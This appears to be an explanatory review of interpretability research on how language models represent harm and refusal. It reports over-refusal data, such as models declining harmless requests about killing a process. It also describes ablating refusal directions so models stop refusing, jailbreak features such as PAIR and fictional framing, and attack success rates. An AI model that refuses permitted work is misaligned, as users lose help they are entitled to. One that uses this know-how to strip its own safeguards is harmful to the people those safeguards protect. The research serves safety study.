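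| | General harm | Crime | Hate speech | Treats model as a person | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Treats model as a person | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1 |

Sampling noise doesn't explain the low values, because independent samples from one category gave directions with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter doesn't explain them either, because each category covers many subjects.

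Cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which are typical here, can arise without any common refusal feature, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of ordinary prompts. If the average for ordinary prompts and the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the ordinary average then meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. The similarities of 0.92 between crime and hate speech and 0.13 between general harm and incomplete requests are more informative.

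### Why different directions can have similar effects

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions makes a model refuse. At the strength reported for Gemma, each of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of harmful test prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

Some of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since differences between directions can't show up when a model refuses nearly everything. At 60% of that strength, the direction for incomplete requests led Gemma to refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while the one for hate speech led it to refuse all of them. In Qwen 7B, adding the direction for incomplete requests left refusal rates about the same, at 50% for harmful prompts and 47% for harmless ones.

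Overlap between the directions accounts for another part. The direction for indeterminate requests has a cosine of 0.31 with the one for general harm, so adding 100 units of the first moves the hidden state 31 units along the second. Adding 30 units of the general-harm direction alone makes Gemma refuse 59% of harmless prompts. But overlap can't explain everything. Adding 100 units of the direction for incomplete requests moves the state only 13 units towards general harm, yet Gemma then refuses about 90% of harmless prompts, compared with 25% when 10 units of the general-harm direction are added.

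So the direction for incomplete requests must cause refusals partly in some other way, and the wording of the answers suggests how. In Gemma, 76% of the refusals it caused were complaints that the request was unclear. Along the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, all the refusals were about what an AI can't do, even when the request was for help with a theft. The classifier counts both kinds of answer simply as refusals. The contrast is weaker in the other two models, where safety was the most common reason for refusal along the direction for treating the model as a person, at 48% of refusals in Llama-3 8B and 64% in Qwen 7B.

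To look for shared components, the researchers used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and the matching number $z_j$, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. A latent "fires" when it is above zero. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognisable feature, but training doesn't guarantee this.

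For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the latents by how much more often they fire on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A latent that fires on 90% of the first set and 10% of the second scores 0.8. Adding the average direction of the top ten latents raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, much as adding the difference in means had. Combining the top-ranked latents also approximately reproduced the original directions, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of many of the same latents, plus a few others that shape the style of the refusal.

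It is less certain how much the categories share. At layer 20, 893 latents appear in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories, but this probably overstates the overlap. Only a small fraction of the SAE's 16,384 latents fire on any one token, so lists of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish the two sets of prompts. The overlap among the top ten would be better evidence. The features are also hard to label simply. Latent 550 seems to detect harmful public messages on the pooled prompts, but unsupported media on the prompts about capability.

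Ablation results are mixed. With a safety direction removed, Gemma refused none of the prompts about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but still refused 34% to 45% of those that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or addressed to it as a person. It had refused all of these prompts before. Some refusals therefore seem not to depend on the direction, but the result also depends heavily on which prompts are used to compute it. Two directions computed from the same benchmark, WildGuardMix, stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals on a common test set, so a weak effect may only mean that the direction is a poor estimate.

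The same caution applies to the evidence for a shared core. According to the main results, a direction drawn from an even mixture of all 11 categories stops 81.1% of Gemma's refusals. In the appendix, however, that figure is the best run with a different selection of prompts, and the even mixture averages 45.8%.

### Several detectors, one dominant direction

Instead of comparing two sets of prompts, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared the hidden states of one model before and after safety training. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses plainly harmful requests, and trained it further on a mixture of jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless ones. At each layer they took the hidden states where the answer begins, $x$ before training and $x'$ after it, and fitted the linear map that best predicts one from the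 other:

$$x' \approx Wx + b$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. Apart from the constant shift $b$, the change is therefore $W - I$. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into orthogonal directions, each with a singular value that measures the size of its contribution. If the singular values were 6, 2 and 1, with squares 36, 4 and 1, the first direction would account for 36/41, or 88%, of the change.

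With supervised training, a single direction accounted for most of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. With preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising through the last layer.

At layers 14 and 15, the dominant direction responds mainly to words that name the harmful subject, such as "divisive ideologies". Several smaller directions at layer 14 respond to how a jailbreak prompt is framed. One responds to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and another to "Sure, I'm happy to help" together with "imagine". When Pan and colleagues removed this last direction, the model stopped refusing prompts from PAIR, an automated attack that relies on that pattern,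 but still refused other attacks. When they removed the dominant direction of layer 25, the model completely lost its ability to refuse.

The directions at layer 14 contribute unequally to the dominant direction at layer 25. The estimated contribution is 0.517 for layer 14's dominant direction, 0.094 for the ChatGPT direction, 0.086 for the "happy to help" direction, and −0.108 for the fictional framing direction, so fictional framing weakens the later signal. These results are consistent with several detectors feeding into a bottleneck. The accuracy of refusal predictions from these directions levels off after layer 15, but their confidence keeps growing.

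Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a feature the model had before the training, such as recognising toxic content, may not appear in the change their method examines. The smaller directions unsurprisingly track jailbreak wording, since the harmful half of the training data included jailbreaks made with several known methods, including PAIR. The paper's main text describes the supervised training as teaching the model to refuse, but the appendix describes it as teaching the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. If the appendix is right, the dominant direction in the supervised version may partly represent a label.

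### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Two directions with a cosine near zero can still affect each other. Removing one leaves the projection on the other roughly unchanged at that layer, but the next layer can mix the two. Suppose a layer turns the hidden state (a, b) into (a, a + b), so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 4). If an experimenter sets the first entry to zero before this layer, the input is (0, 1) and so is the output. The second entry ends up at 1 instead of 4, even though the two axes are orthogonal.

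Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this in practice in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent to search for a direction orthogonal to the difference in means that still controls refusal. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the hidden states of later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

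Adding this condition to the search still produced several directions that control refusal, although each additional direction had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together reduced refusals more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not reduce refusals more than ablating one.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found regions of refusal directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone contains every combination of a few orthogonal basis vectors with coefficients of zero or more. With basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), because the latter has a negative coefficient. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the dimension grew, more of the sampled directions had weak effects,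 especially in the smaller Qwen models.

A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms, because any vector that overlaps enough with a single refusal feature could cause refusals under activation addition. The ablation results are stronger evidence for several mechanisms because a single feature explains them less easily. If five orthogonal vectors overlap equally with one feature, each has a cosine of 0.45 with it, and in the simplest case ablating one of them removes only a fifth of the feature's strength. However, all the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers generated with the help of the difference in means. They note that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

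### Separate mechanisms or several views of one?

Angles between directions can't show whether a model has one safety direction or several. Two estimates of the same feature will differ if their prompts differ in style, and estimates of two separate features will look alike if the features always occur together in the prompts.

Selective effects are better evidence. If removing direction A stops only refusals of type 1, and removing direction B stops only refusals of type 2, the two types depend on at least partly different machinery. None of these studies shows this pattern cleanly for two kinds of refusal. Pan and colleagues found half of it. Removing the "happy to help" direction affected only PAIR prompts, but removing the dominant direction affected all prompts, as one would expect if the first direction were a specialized part of a mechanism that all the refusals share.

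Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction changed both the model's judgement of harm and its tendency to refuse, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgement. This suggests that recognising harm is a separate step that leads to refusal. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that refusal itself has several independent mechanisms.

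Combined ablations are weaker evidence of separate safety directions than they seem, because removing two rough estimates of one feature may work better than removing either just by removing more of that feature. Wollschläger and colleagues' comparison with several differences in means makes this explanation less likely. But directions that don't affect one another's strength can still feed into the same final decision. To rule that out, researchers would have to block the suspected common direction in later layers and check whether the earlier ones still influence refusal.

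### Two places for one "safety layer"

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, "the safety layer" may refer to two different layers. The two steps may also occur at different token positions, since the signal for harm is clearest at the end of the request and the signal for refusal is clearest at the end of the template. In that case, a layer number without a token position doesn't fully identify where either step happens.

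The usual experiment compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones at the last template token, which isn't enough to determine which step has been found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work and describe the layer they study as downstream of where the model identifies harm. In Pan and colleagues' model, layer 14 is a reasonable answer if the question is where jailbreak features appear, and layer 25 if the question is where removing a direction stops refusals.

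Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its harmfulness signal. A detector they built on that signal performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. A monitor can therefore keep detecting harmful requests at a place in the model where protecting the weights would do little to preserve refusals.

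## How were the safety layers located from hidden states?

Li and colleagues searched directly for the layers most crucial to a model's security, which they call *safety layers*. Most of the studies so far instead looked for a direction and chose the layer as part of that search. Their paper, which appeared in 2024 and then at the ICLR conference in 2025, covers four small chat models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini.

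The method has two stages. Hidden states supply a rough range of layers, and an experiment on the weights then sets its exact bounds.

### Angles between pairs of prompts

Li and colleagues put 100 normal questions and 100 malicious ones into the same template, which ends with "### Response:". After each layer, they recorded the hidden state at the final colon, which is the last token of every prompt. They then randomly drew 500 pairs of each kind (two normal prompts, two malicious ones, or one of each) and computed the cosine similarity of the two hidden states at every layer.

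Before the first layer, every pair has a similarity of 1, because the colon always has the same embedding. The similarity falls as the layers add information from the request, and it falls furthest for the mixed pairs. The similarity between two malicious prompts stays high. Li and colleagues connect this with the fact that aligned models nearly always begin their refusals with the same few words.

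Cosine similarity is an awkward scale for this comparison because it compresses small angles. Widening an angle from 0 to 10 degrees lowers the cosine by only 0.015, while widening it from 50 to 60 degrees lowers it by 0.14. A small difference in the early layers, where the hidden states are nearly parallel, could easily go unnoticed. Li and colleagues therefore switched to angles. For two normal prompts $n$ and $n'$ and a malicious prompt $m$, the gap at layer $k$ is

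$$\Delta_k = \operatorname{avg}\big[\,\angle(n_k, m_k) - \angle(n_k, n'_k)\,\big]$$

where $n_k$ is the hidden state of prompt $n$ at the output of layer $k$, and the average runs over the random draws. If the normal pair has a cosine of 0.8 and the mixed pair 0.6, the angles are about 37 and 53 degrees, and the gap is 16 degrees.

In all four aligned models, the gap is almost zero in the first few layers, starts to grow quickly somewhere in the middle, and then levels off. Li and colleagues ran the same test on the base versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma (Phi-3 has no public base version) and found no noticeable gap at any layer. They conclude that safety layers result from safety training.

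### What the gap can miss

The comparison with base models is a useful control. Malicious and normal questions may differ in style as well as intent, but the base models showed no gap when given the same questions, so a difference in style isn't enough to produce one. Li and colleagues also argue that a difference in style would show up from the earliest layers. That argument is less convincing, because any difference between prompts can reach the colon only through attention, and differences in style could also take several layers to get there.

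They also take the flat curves to mean that base models can't tell the two kinds of question apart. The measure can't establish this. Suppose every hidden state is scaled to length 1, and let $\bar n$ and $\bar m$ be the averages over normal and malicious prompts. The average cosine is then $\bar n \cdot \bar n$ for two normal prompts and $\bar n \cdot \bar m$ for a mixed pair, so the gap in cosine similarity is

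$$\bar n \cdot \bar n - \bar n \cdot \bar m = \bar n \cdot (\bar n - \bar m)$$

This gap is the difference in means with its sign reversed, measured only along the normal average. If the normal prompts average (0.8, 0) and the malicious ones (0.8, 0.5), both kinds of pair have an average cosine of 0.64 and the gap is zero. The groups still differ in the second entry, which a probe could detect. Angles can miss such differences in much the same way. A gap is therefore good evidence that the hidden states differ, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they don't, and probes may succeed at layers where the angles show no gap.

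Part of the gap could also come from instruction training, which taught the aligned models to answer like an assistant, with varied openings for normal questions and a fixed one for refusals. The test also can't separate harm from refusal. Li and colleagues read only the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal clearest, so the gap may appear well after the model has represented the harm at an earlier token.

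### Turning up the weights and counting refusals

The curve gives a starting range, from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off. Li and colleagues consider this range imprecise, because a cosine discards much of the information in a hidden state and the curve is only an average. To refine it, they multiply the weights of all the layers in the range by a constant $\alpha$ close to 1 and see how the model's behaviour changes.

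Scaling up a layer's weights increases its contribution to the residual stream by more than the scaling factor. In an attention head, multiplying both the value and output matrices by 1.2 multiplies the head's contribution by 1.44 if nothing else changes. Scaling up the query and key matrices also concentrates the head's attention further on the tokens that already receive the most.

Li and colleagues first judged the result by how many of 520 harmful requests the model was still inclined to answer. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.2 cut that number from 29 to 9, and adding layer 6 to the range left it at 9. With so few requests left, they couldn't use the count to distinguish one range from another.

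They turned to over-refusal instead. They assembled 721 harmless questions that contain a dangerous-sounding verb, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counted how many the model refused. Aligned models open refusals with fixed phrases, so the first four to eight tokens of each answer were enough for the count. The search then runs as follows:

1. Take the starting range from the angle curve and count refusals with the weights unchanged.
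2. Scale the range by $\alpha$. Keep the lower bound fixed and move the upper bound until the number of refusals peaks.
3. Keep that upper bound and move the lower bound in the same way.

With $\alpha$ below 1 the layers contribute less, and the search looks for the fewest refusals.

The choice of $\alpha$ needs care. At 1.5, Llama-3 answered a question about ways to kill time with repetitive text about trying to make a smile. At 1.05, the counts for different ranges hardly differed. Li and colleagues move $\alpha$ away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the counts for neighbouring ranges have a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20 questions. This ensures that the counts vary enough to show a peak, but the peak could be in a different place at another $\alpha$.

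### The search in Llama-2 and Phi-3

Without scaling, Llama-2 refused 169 of the 721 questions and Phi-3 refused 270. Li and colleagues scaled Llama-2 by 1.15 and Phi-3 by 0.8, with these results:

| Bound being moved | Llama-2 layers scaled up | Refusals | Phi-3 layers scaled down | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 9–12 | 187 | 11–13 | 209 |
| Upper | 9–13 | 227 | 11–14 | 190 |
| Upper | 9–14 | **237** | 11–15 | **149** |
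| Upper | 9–15 | 218 | 11–16 | 181 |
| Upper | 9–16 | 219 | 11–17 | 189 |
| Lower | 8–14 | 263 | 13–15 | 237 |
| Lower | 7–14 | 268 | 12–15 | 182 |
| Lower | 6–14 | **297** | 11–15 | **149** |
| Lower | 5–14 | 189 | 10–15 | 177 |
| Lower | 4–14 | 202 | 9–15 | 163 |

In Llama-2, with the lower bound of the scaled range set at layer 9, the number of refused questions peaks when the upper bound is layer 14. Moving the lower bound down to layer 6 raises that number to 297, or 41% of the questions, compared with 23% before scaling. In Phi-3, scaling layers 11 to 15 reduces refusals from 37% to 21%.

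Some of these bounds are much clearer than others. Llama-2's upper bound beats layer 13 by only ten questions out of 721, so a different set of questions might have reversed the order. Its lower bound is far clearer, since adding layer 5 removes 108 refusals.

Li and colleagues attribute such drops to dilution. They argue that the added layer has little to do with safety, so scaling it reduces the relative weight of the safety-related layers. A fall of 108 seems too large for that, because layers 6 to 14 are still scaled by 1.15 when layer 5 is added, and one more scaled layer shouldn't outweigh those nine. More likely, strengthening layer 5 changes the input to the later layers in a way that either suppresses refusals or disrupts the computation more generally. In that case, a drop at the boundary means that the added layer does affect refusals, but scaling it up reduces them.

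Phi-3 provides a good check on the choice of $\alpha$, because scaling its layers up or down gave the same range. When Li and colleagues scaled them up by 1.2 instead of down, refusals peaked at 368, again for layers 11 to 15.

### The published ranges

Counting layers from 0, the final ranges are:

| Model | Safety layers | Layers in model | Relative depth | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
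| Llama-3 8B | 6–12 | 32 | 0.19–0.38 | 22% |
| Llama-2 7B | 6–14 | 32 | 0.19–0.44 | 28% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 18 | 0.33–0.61 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 32 | 0.34–0.47 | 16% |

The word "middle" describes these layers only loosely, because three of the four ranges lie entirely in the first half of the network, and the ranges for the two Llama models begin less than a fifth of the way in.

Arditi and colleagues studied three of these models and took their refusal directions from layers within these ranges. After adjusting for the difference in numbering, the directions come from the outputs of layer 11 in Llama-3 8B, layer 13 in Llama-2 7B and layer 9 in Gemma 2B, all in the upper part of their ranges. That would make sense if the safety layers build up the refusal signal and the signal is easiest to use towards the end of them. However, three models are few, and a layer could easily fall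 by chance within a range that covers a quarter of the network.

### How much of the answer comes from hidden states?

Li and colleagues set the bounds of their ranges by changing weights, although the ranges are sometimes described as a finding about hidden states. The weight experiment kept the lower bound suggested by the angle curve in Phi-3 but moved it from layer 9 to layer 6 in Llama-2. A third of the published Llama-2 block therefore lies before the range that the hidden states suggested. Scaling those three layers raised the number of refusals from 237 to 297.

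These results can be consistent. Layers 6 to 8 might process the tokens of the request and prepare information that reaches the colon, where the angle test is applied, only in later layers. They might also have a more general effect, such as making verbs more prominent, which raises refusals when the questions have been chosen for their verbs. The refusal counts can't distinguish these possibilities. The method combines the angle test with refusal counts, so when its layer range agrees or disagrees with another method's, it matters which part is responsible.

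### Swapping halves of the network

Li and colleagues also proposed that the layers before the safety layers carry out a preliminary reading of the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the layers after them analyze meaning. One piece of evidence is a transplant between the base and aligned versions of Llama-3 8B, which have the same architecture.

They replaced layers 16 to 31 of the base model with the same layers from the aligned model, then asked the hybrid 100 malicious questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence, detail and relevance. The hybrid averaged 3.19, compared with 1.88 for the unmodified base model, and showed no tendency to refuse. When they instead transplanted the first half, which includes the safety layers, the average was only 2.03. They infer that the later layers are responsible for understanding and logical output.

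The missing refusals are the more interesting result, because they suggest that the aligned model's second half can't produce refusals without something its own first half normally supplies. The jump in quality makes it less likely that the transplant just broke the model. But Li and colleagues don't report how often the model refused after the opposite swap, which is the result that bears most directly on their claim. If layers 6 to 12 detect malicious intent, a base model with those layers might start to refuse, or at least represent malicious questions differently. The swap also moved layers 0 to 5 and 13 to 15, so even a positive result wouldn't have singled out the safety layers. The grades measure answer quality, which has no clear connection with safety.

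The rest of the evidence for the three stages comes from attention maps of Llama-2 and Phi-3. In the examples shown, the early layers attend mostly to words such as "how" and "the", the safety layers shift gradually towards words that carry meaning, and the later layers concentrate on key phrases. Li and colleagues also report that the hidden states of different normal questions vary more after the safety layers than before them. They observed these patterns on a handful of short questions and did not intervene to test whether the attention matters.

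The proposed order is also odd. A model that detects malicious intent before it analyses meaning would have to rely on fairly shallow cues, such as individual words. This could explain why it refuses a harmless request to kill a process, but it's harder to reconcile with models that recognise harm in innocuous wording. It seems more plausible that the stages overlap and that understanding begins well before the safety layers end. Li and colleagues mention that Leong and colleagues (2024) divide the process differently, into recognising a harmful instruction, adopting a refusing tone and completing the response. They describe their own account as something to explore further, and their evidence from a single model pair and a few attention maps doesn't support a stronger claim.

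### Repeating the angle analysis

When Li and colleagues replaced their template with each model's own chat template, the angle gap still opened and levelled off at nearly the same layers.

A separate team repeated the analysis on the same four models in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). Besides the original malicious questions, they used nine new sets of 100, drawn from a public collection of harmful questions. Every set produced the same three phases (no gap, a widening gap, a plateau) at closely matching layers, so the result doesn't depend on one set of malicious questions. The replication is less informative about the normal questions, which the team didn't vary. These matter at least as much, because the gap is measured from them.

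Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to two more model families in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They drew 500 pairs of each kind and tested Llama-3 8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 and Qwen2.5 7B. In all three, the gap was near zero in the earliest layers, widened rapidly from the middle layers and then stabilised. Their normal prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, and their malicious prompts came from jailbreak attacks, which tend to differ from everyday instructions in length and framing as well as intent. They had no base models for comparison, so their curves can't show how much of the gap comes from those differences.

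The curves support the claim that aligned models begin to separate the two kinds of prompt in the middle of the network, at least at the last token. Zhang and colleagues say that the curves directly validate the existence of safety layers, but they didn't scale any weights, so they didn't test the exact ranges or whether the layers where the gap widens matter most for refusing.

Some uses don't need exact layer ranges. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) identifies safety-sensitive layers and uses their hidden states to find fine-tuning examples that would weaken a model's refusals. Removing those examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning. This method only needs a layer with informative hidden states, and neighbouring layers may work just as well.

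### Is over-refusal a fair stand-in for safety?

The search for exact bounds assumes that the layers that most affect over-refusal also most affect the refusal of harmful requests. There is decent evidence that the two are connected. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the probabilities of refusing truly toxic and seemingly toxic prompts rise and fall together during safety training. The paper attributes this to the similarity between the two kinds of prompt, measured by the inner product of their gradients. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

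Zhang and colleagues found a similar overlap in hidden states. They trained probes to separate 100 malicious prompts from 100 everyday instructions, then applied them to 100 harmless prompts of the kind models tend to refuse. The probes mostly classified these as malicious, and a repeat with 1,000 prompts per group gave the same result. However, they had removed from the everyday instructions anything a model might wrongly refuse, so the probes may have learned to detect sensitive subject matter, which harmless but risky-sounding prompts share with malicious ones.

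They also decoded Llama-3's hidden states at each layer into the most likely output words. Everyday instructions gave words like "sure" and "glad", malicious ones gave "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the harmless prompts prone to refusal gave a mixture of both. This suggests that these harmless prompts sit close to the boundary between answering and refusing. They are useful for the search because a small change in the weights can change whether the model refuses many of them.

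A sensitive measure can still be biased, though, and models that are about equally safe can differ widely in over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues applied seven existing defences to Llama-3 8B, and every one lowered the average attack success rate but raised over-refusal. Two of them reached almost the same attack success rate (5.2% and 5.5%, down from 13.7%), but one raised over-refusal from 40% to 56% and the other to 76%. With the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, the model became safer and also refused fewer harmless requests, with an attack success rate of 8.6% and over-refusal of 25%.

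Training made these changes, and it could separate the two kinds of refusal in ways that scaling a few layers can't. Still, the changes make it risky to assume that the range with the most over-refusal matters most for safety. The choice of questions adds to the risk because all 721 contain a dangerous-sounding verb, so the search may favour layers that respond to such verbs over layers that detect what the person wants. Llama-3 answered the same number of harmful requests with or without layer 6, so that layer's place in the published range depends entirely on the over-refusal count.

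### One block, one bound at a time

The search assumes, rather than shows, that the safety layers are contiguous, because it can only return a contiguous block. If two separate groups of layers mattered for refusal, it would return one of them, or a block that covers both and the layers in between.

Moving one bound at a time is also a shortcut. A network of 32 layers has 528 contiguous ranges, and Li and colleagues report counts for ten of them in Llama-2. The shortcut works if the best upper bound is the same for every lower bound. In Phi-3, the search doesn't depend on this assumption near the reported range, because the lower bound didn't move and all the neighbouring upper bounds were tested with it. In Llama-2, Li and colleagues chose the upper bound of 14 while the lower bound was 9, then moved the lower bound to 6. The range 6–15 or 6–13 might have produced more refusals than 6–14,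 but the published counts include neither. The big drop at layer 5 is a reason to expect that moving a bound could change the results in unexpected ways.

The published counts also stop two layers beyond each upper bound, so they show only a local peak, but Li and colleagues' definition requires the chosen bound to give a higher count than every alternative.

### An attempt to reproduce the search

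Li, Su and colleagues tried to repeat the second stage and couldn't. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, so they built two replacements. One searched for the models' usual refusal phrases, and the other asked GPT-4 Turbo to classify each answer. One of the researchers also classified 100 answers per model by hand. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed closely with the hand labels on all four models (Cohen's kappa between 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Phrase matching agreed less closely, at 0.70 to 0.93.

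Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for Llama-2, even before any scaling. For Llama-3, the counts during the search differed in size from the original ones. For Phi-3, refusals seemed to be lowest when the range extended to the model's last layer, instead of to layer 15. Differences in procedure may explain some of this. Li, Su and colleagues report 731 questions, while the original paper has 721, and small differences in how the text is generated or judged can also shift these counts.

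A comparison within their own experiment is harder to explain away, because they changed only the questions and kept the GPT-4 judge and the original values of $\alpha$. They used two new question sets of the same size from OR-Bench, a large benchmark for over-refusal. They fixed the lower bound at its starting value, extended the upper bound through the network, and found several peaks instead of one. The peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama-2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama-3, whereas the published upper bounds are 14 and 12. In Phi-3, they found no minimum on the new questions. In Gemma, even the original questions gave a curve too smooth to indicate a definite bound.

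These later peaks don't necessarily reveal further safety layers. Scaling layers 9 to 29 changes most of the network, so the extra refusals could come from general disruption. The team also didn't test the lower bounds, including the sharp one at layer 6 in Llama-2. But if the upper bound moves with the choice of harmless questions, it can't be a fixed property of the model. The experiments that froze layers during fine-tuning are separate evidence that the published ranges matter, even if the bounds aren't exact.

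The location of a model's safety layers can also depend on how they are defined. Wei Zhao and colleagues (2024) defined them as the layers whose removal weakens the model's safety most. Li and colleagues note that the layer ranges found this way are entirely different from their own, for instance in Llama-2.

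## How early does a model register that a request is harmful?

In Li and colleagues' angle curves, aligned models hardly separate malicious from normal prompts in the first few layers, and base models don't separate them at any layer. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite using probes in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. Their probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt almost from the first layer, and did about as well on base models as on aligned ones.

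### A probe at every layer

Zhou and colleagues studied base and chat models from five families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The malicious prompts came from three published collections, including AdvBench, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. They drew 500 of these prompts, held out 30% for testing, and recorded the hidden state at the last token after every layer.

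At each layer they trained two probes. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. They deliberately chose weak classifiers because, if a weak classifier can tell the prompts apart, the model's hidden states must already largely separate them.

Both probes did little better than guessing on the embeddings, before any layer had run. Their accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models gave about the same results, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts from ordinary text, before any safety training.

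A second test added a third class, jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded or extended to get past a model's refusals. After the first layer of Mistral 7B v0.2, the SVM scored 32%, about chance for three classes, while the neural network scored 97% on the same hidden states. How early the classes can be told apart therefore depends partly on the probe. By the sixth layer, both probes scored at least 97% in every model.

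Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the model's early layers still register jailbreaks as harmful. But the jailbreaks were labelled as a separate class, so a probe could have recognised them by their length or odd formatting rather than by their harmfulness. A more informative test would be to train a probe only on plain malicious and normal prompts, then check whether it classifies jailbreaks as malicious or normal.

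### How a small angle can hide a clean separation

The probes and the angle curves can both be right. Suppose that at some early layer every malicious prompt has the hidden state (10, 0.3) and every normal prompt has (10, −0.3). The cosine similarity between the two is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 0.3}{10^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{99.91}{100.09} \approx 0.998$$

which is an angle of about 3.4 degrees. On a plot of angles the two groups would almost coincide, yet the sign of the second entry separates them perfectly.

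Irrelevant variation makes the difference even harder to detect from the angle between prompts. Suppose a third entry, unrelated to harm, is 3 for one prompt and −3 for another. The two prompts are then 33.4 degrees apart if both are normal and 33.6 degrees apart if one is malicious. The gap between these angles has shrunk to 0.2 degrees, but a probe that reads the second entry still makes no mistakes.

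An angle measures how large a difference is compared with everything else in the hidden state, while a probe tests for any consistent difference, however small. Zhou and colleagues' data illustrate this. They also plotted their hidden states with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. Like an angle, t-SNE is not very sensitive to small differences. In most of the models, the two groups took 8 or 9 layers to separate clearly, and in base models they never separated well. This is close to the pattern in the angle curves.

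Both results could plausibly mean that a small difference exists from the early layers on, even in base models, and that safety training makes it much larger in the middle of the network. This reading leaves open whether the small difference has anything to do with harm.

### From the early layers to "sorry"

Zhou and colleagues examined the middle layers with the *logit lens*. This technique takes a hidden state from the middle of the network, applies the linear map that normally follows the last layer, and lists the most likely tokens. In the first few layers the tokens were meaningless. Around layers 16 to 24 of Llama-2 7B, normal prompts gave words with a positive tone, which the last layers turned into the opening of a reply. Malicious prompts gave words with a negative tone, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The base model gave formatting words like "answer" for both kinds of prompt.

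They describe three stages. Early layers classify the request as ethical or not. Middle layers associate that judgement with a coarse emotion, a link learned during safety training. Late layers then turn that emotion into the first words of the reply.

To measure how uniform the middle stage is, they defined *Top-K Intermediate Consistency*. For each of $N$ prompts, take the $K$ most likely tokens at layer $l$. Let $f_l(t)$ be the number of prompts whose list includes token $t$, and let $T_l$ be the $K$ tokens with the highest counts. Then

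$$C_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_l} \frac{f_l(t)}{N}$$

For example, with four prompts and $K = 2$, if "sorry" is on all four lists and "cannot" is on three, the consistency is $(1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875$. A value of 1 means every prompt gives the same $K$ tokens.

Zhou and colleagues computed this with $K = 5$ on malicious prompts, averaged it over eight middle layers, and compared it with attack success rates:

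| Model | Mean consistency | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 0.81 | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.66 | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.54 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.48 | 7% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.41 | 39% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.36 | 5% | 48% |
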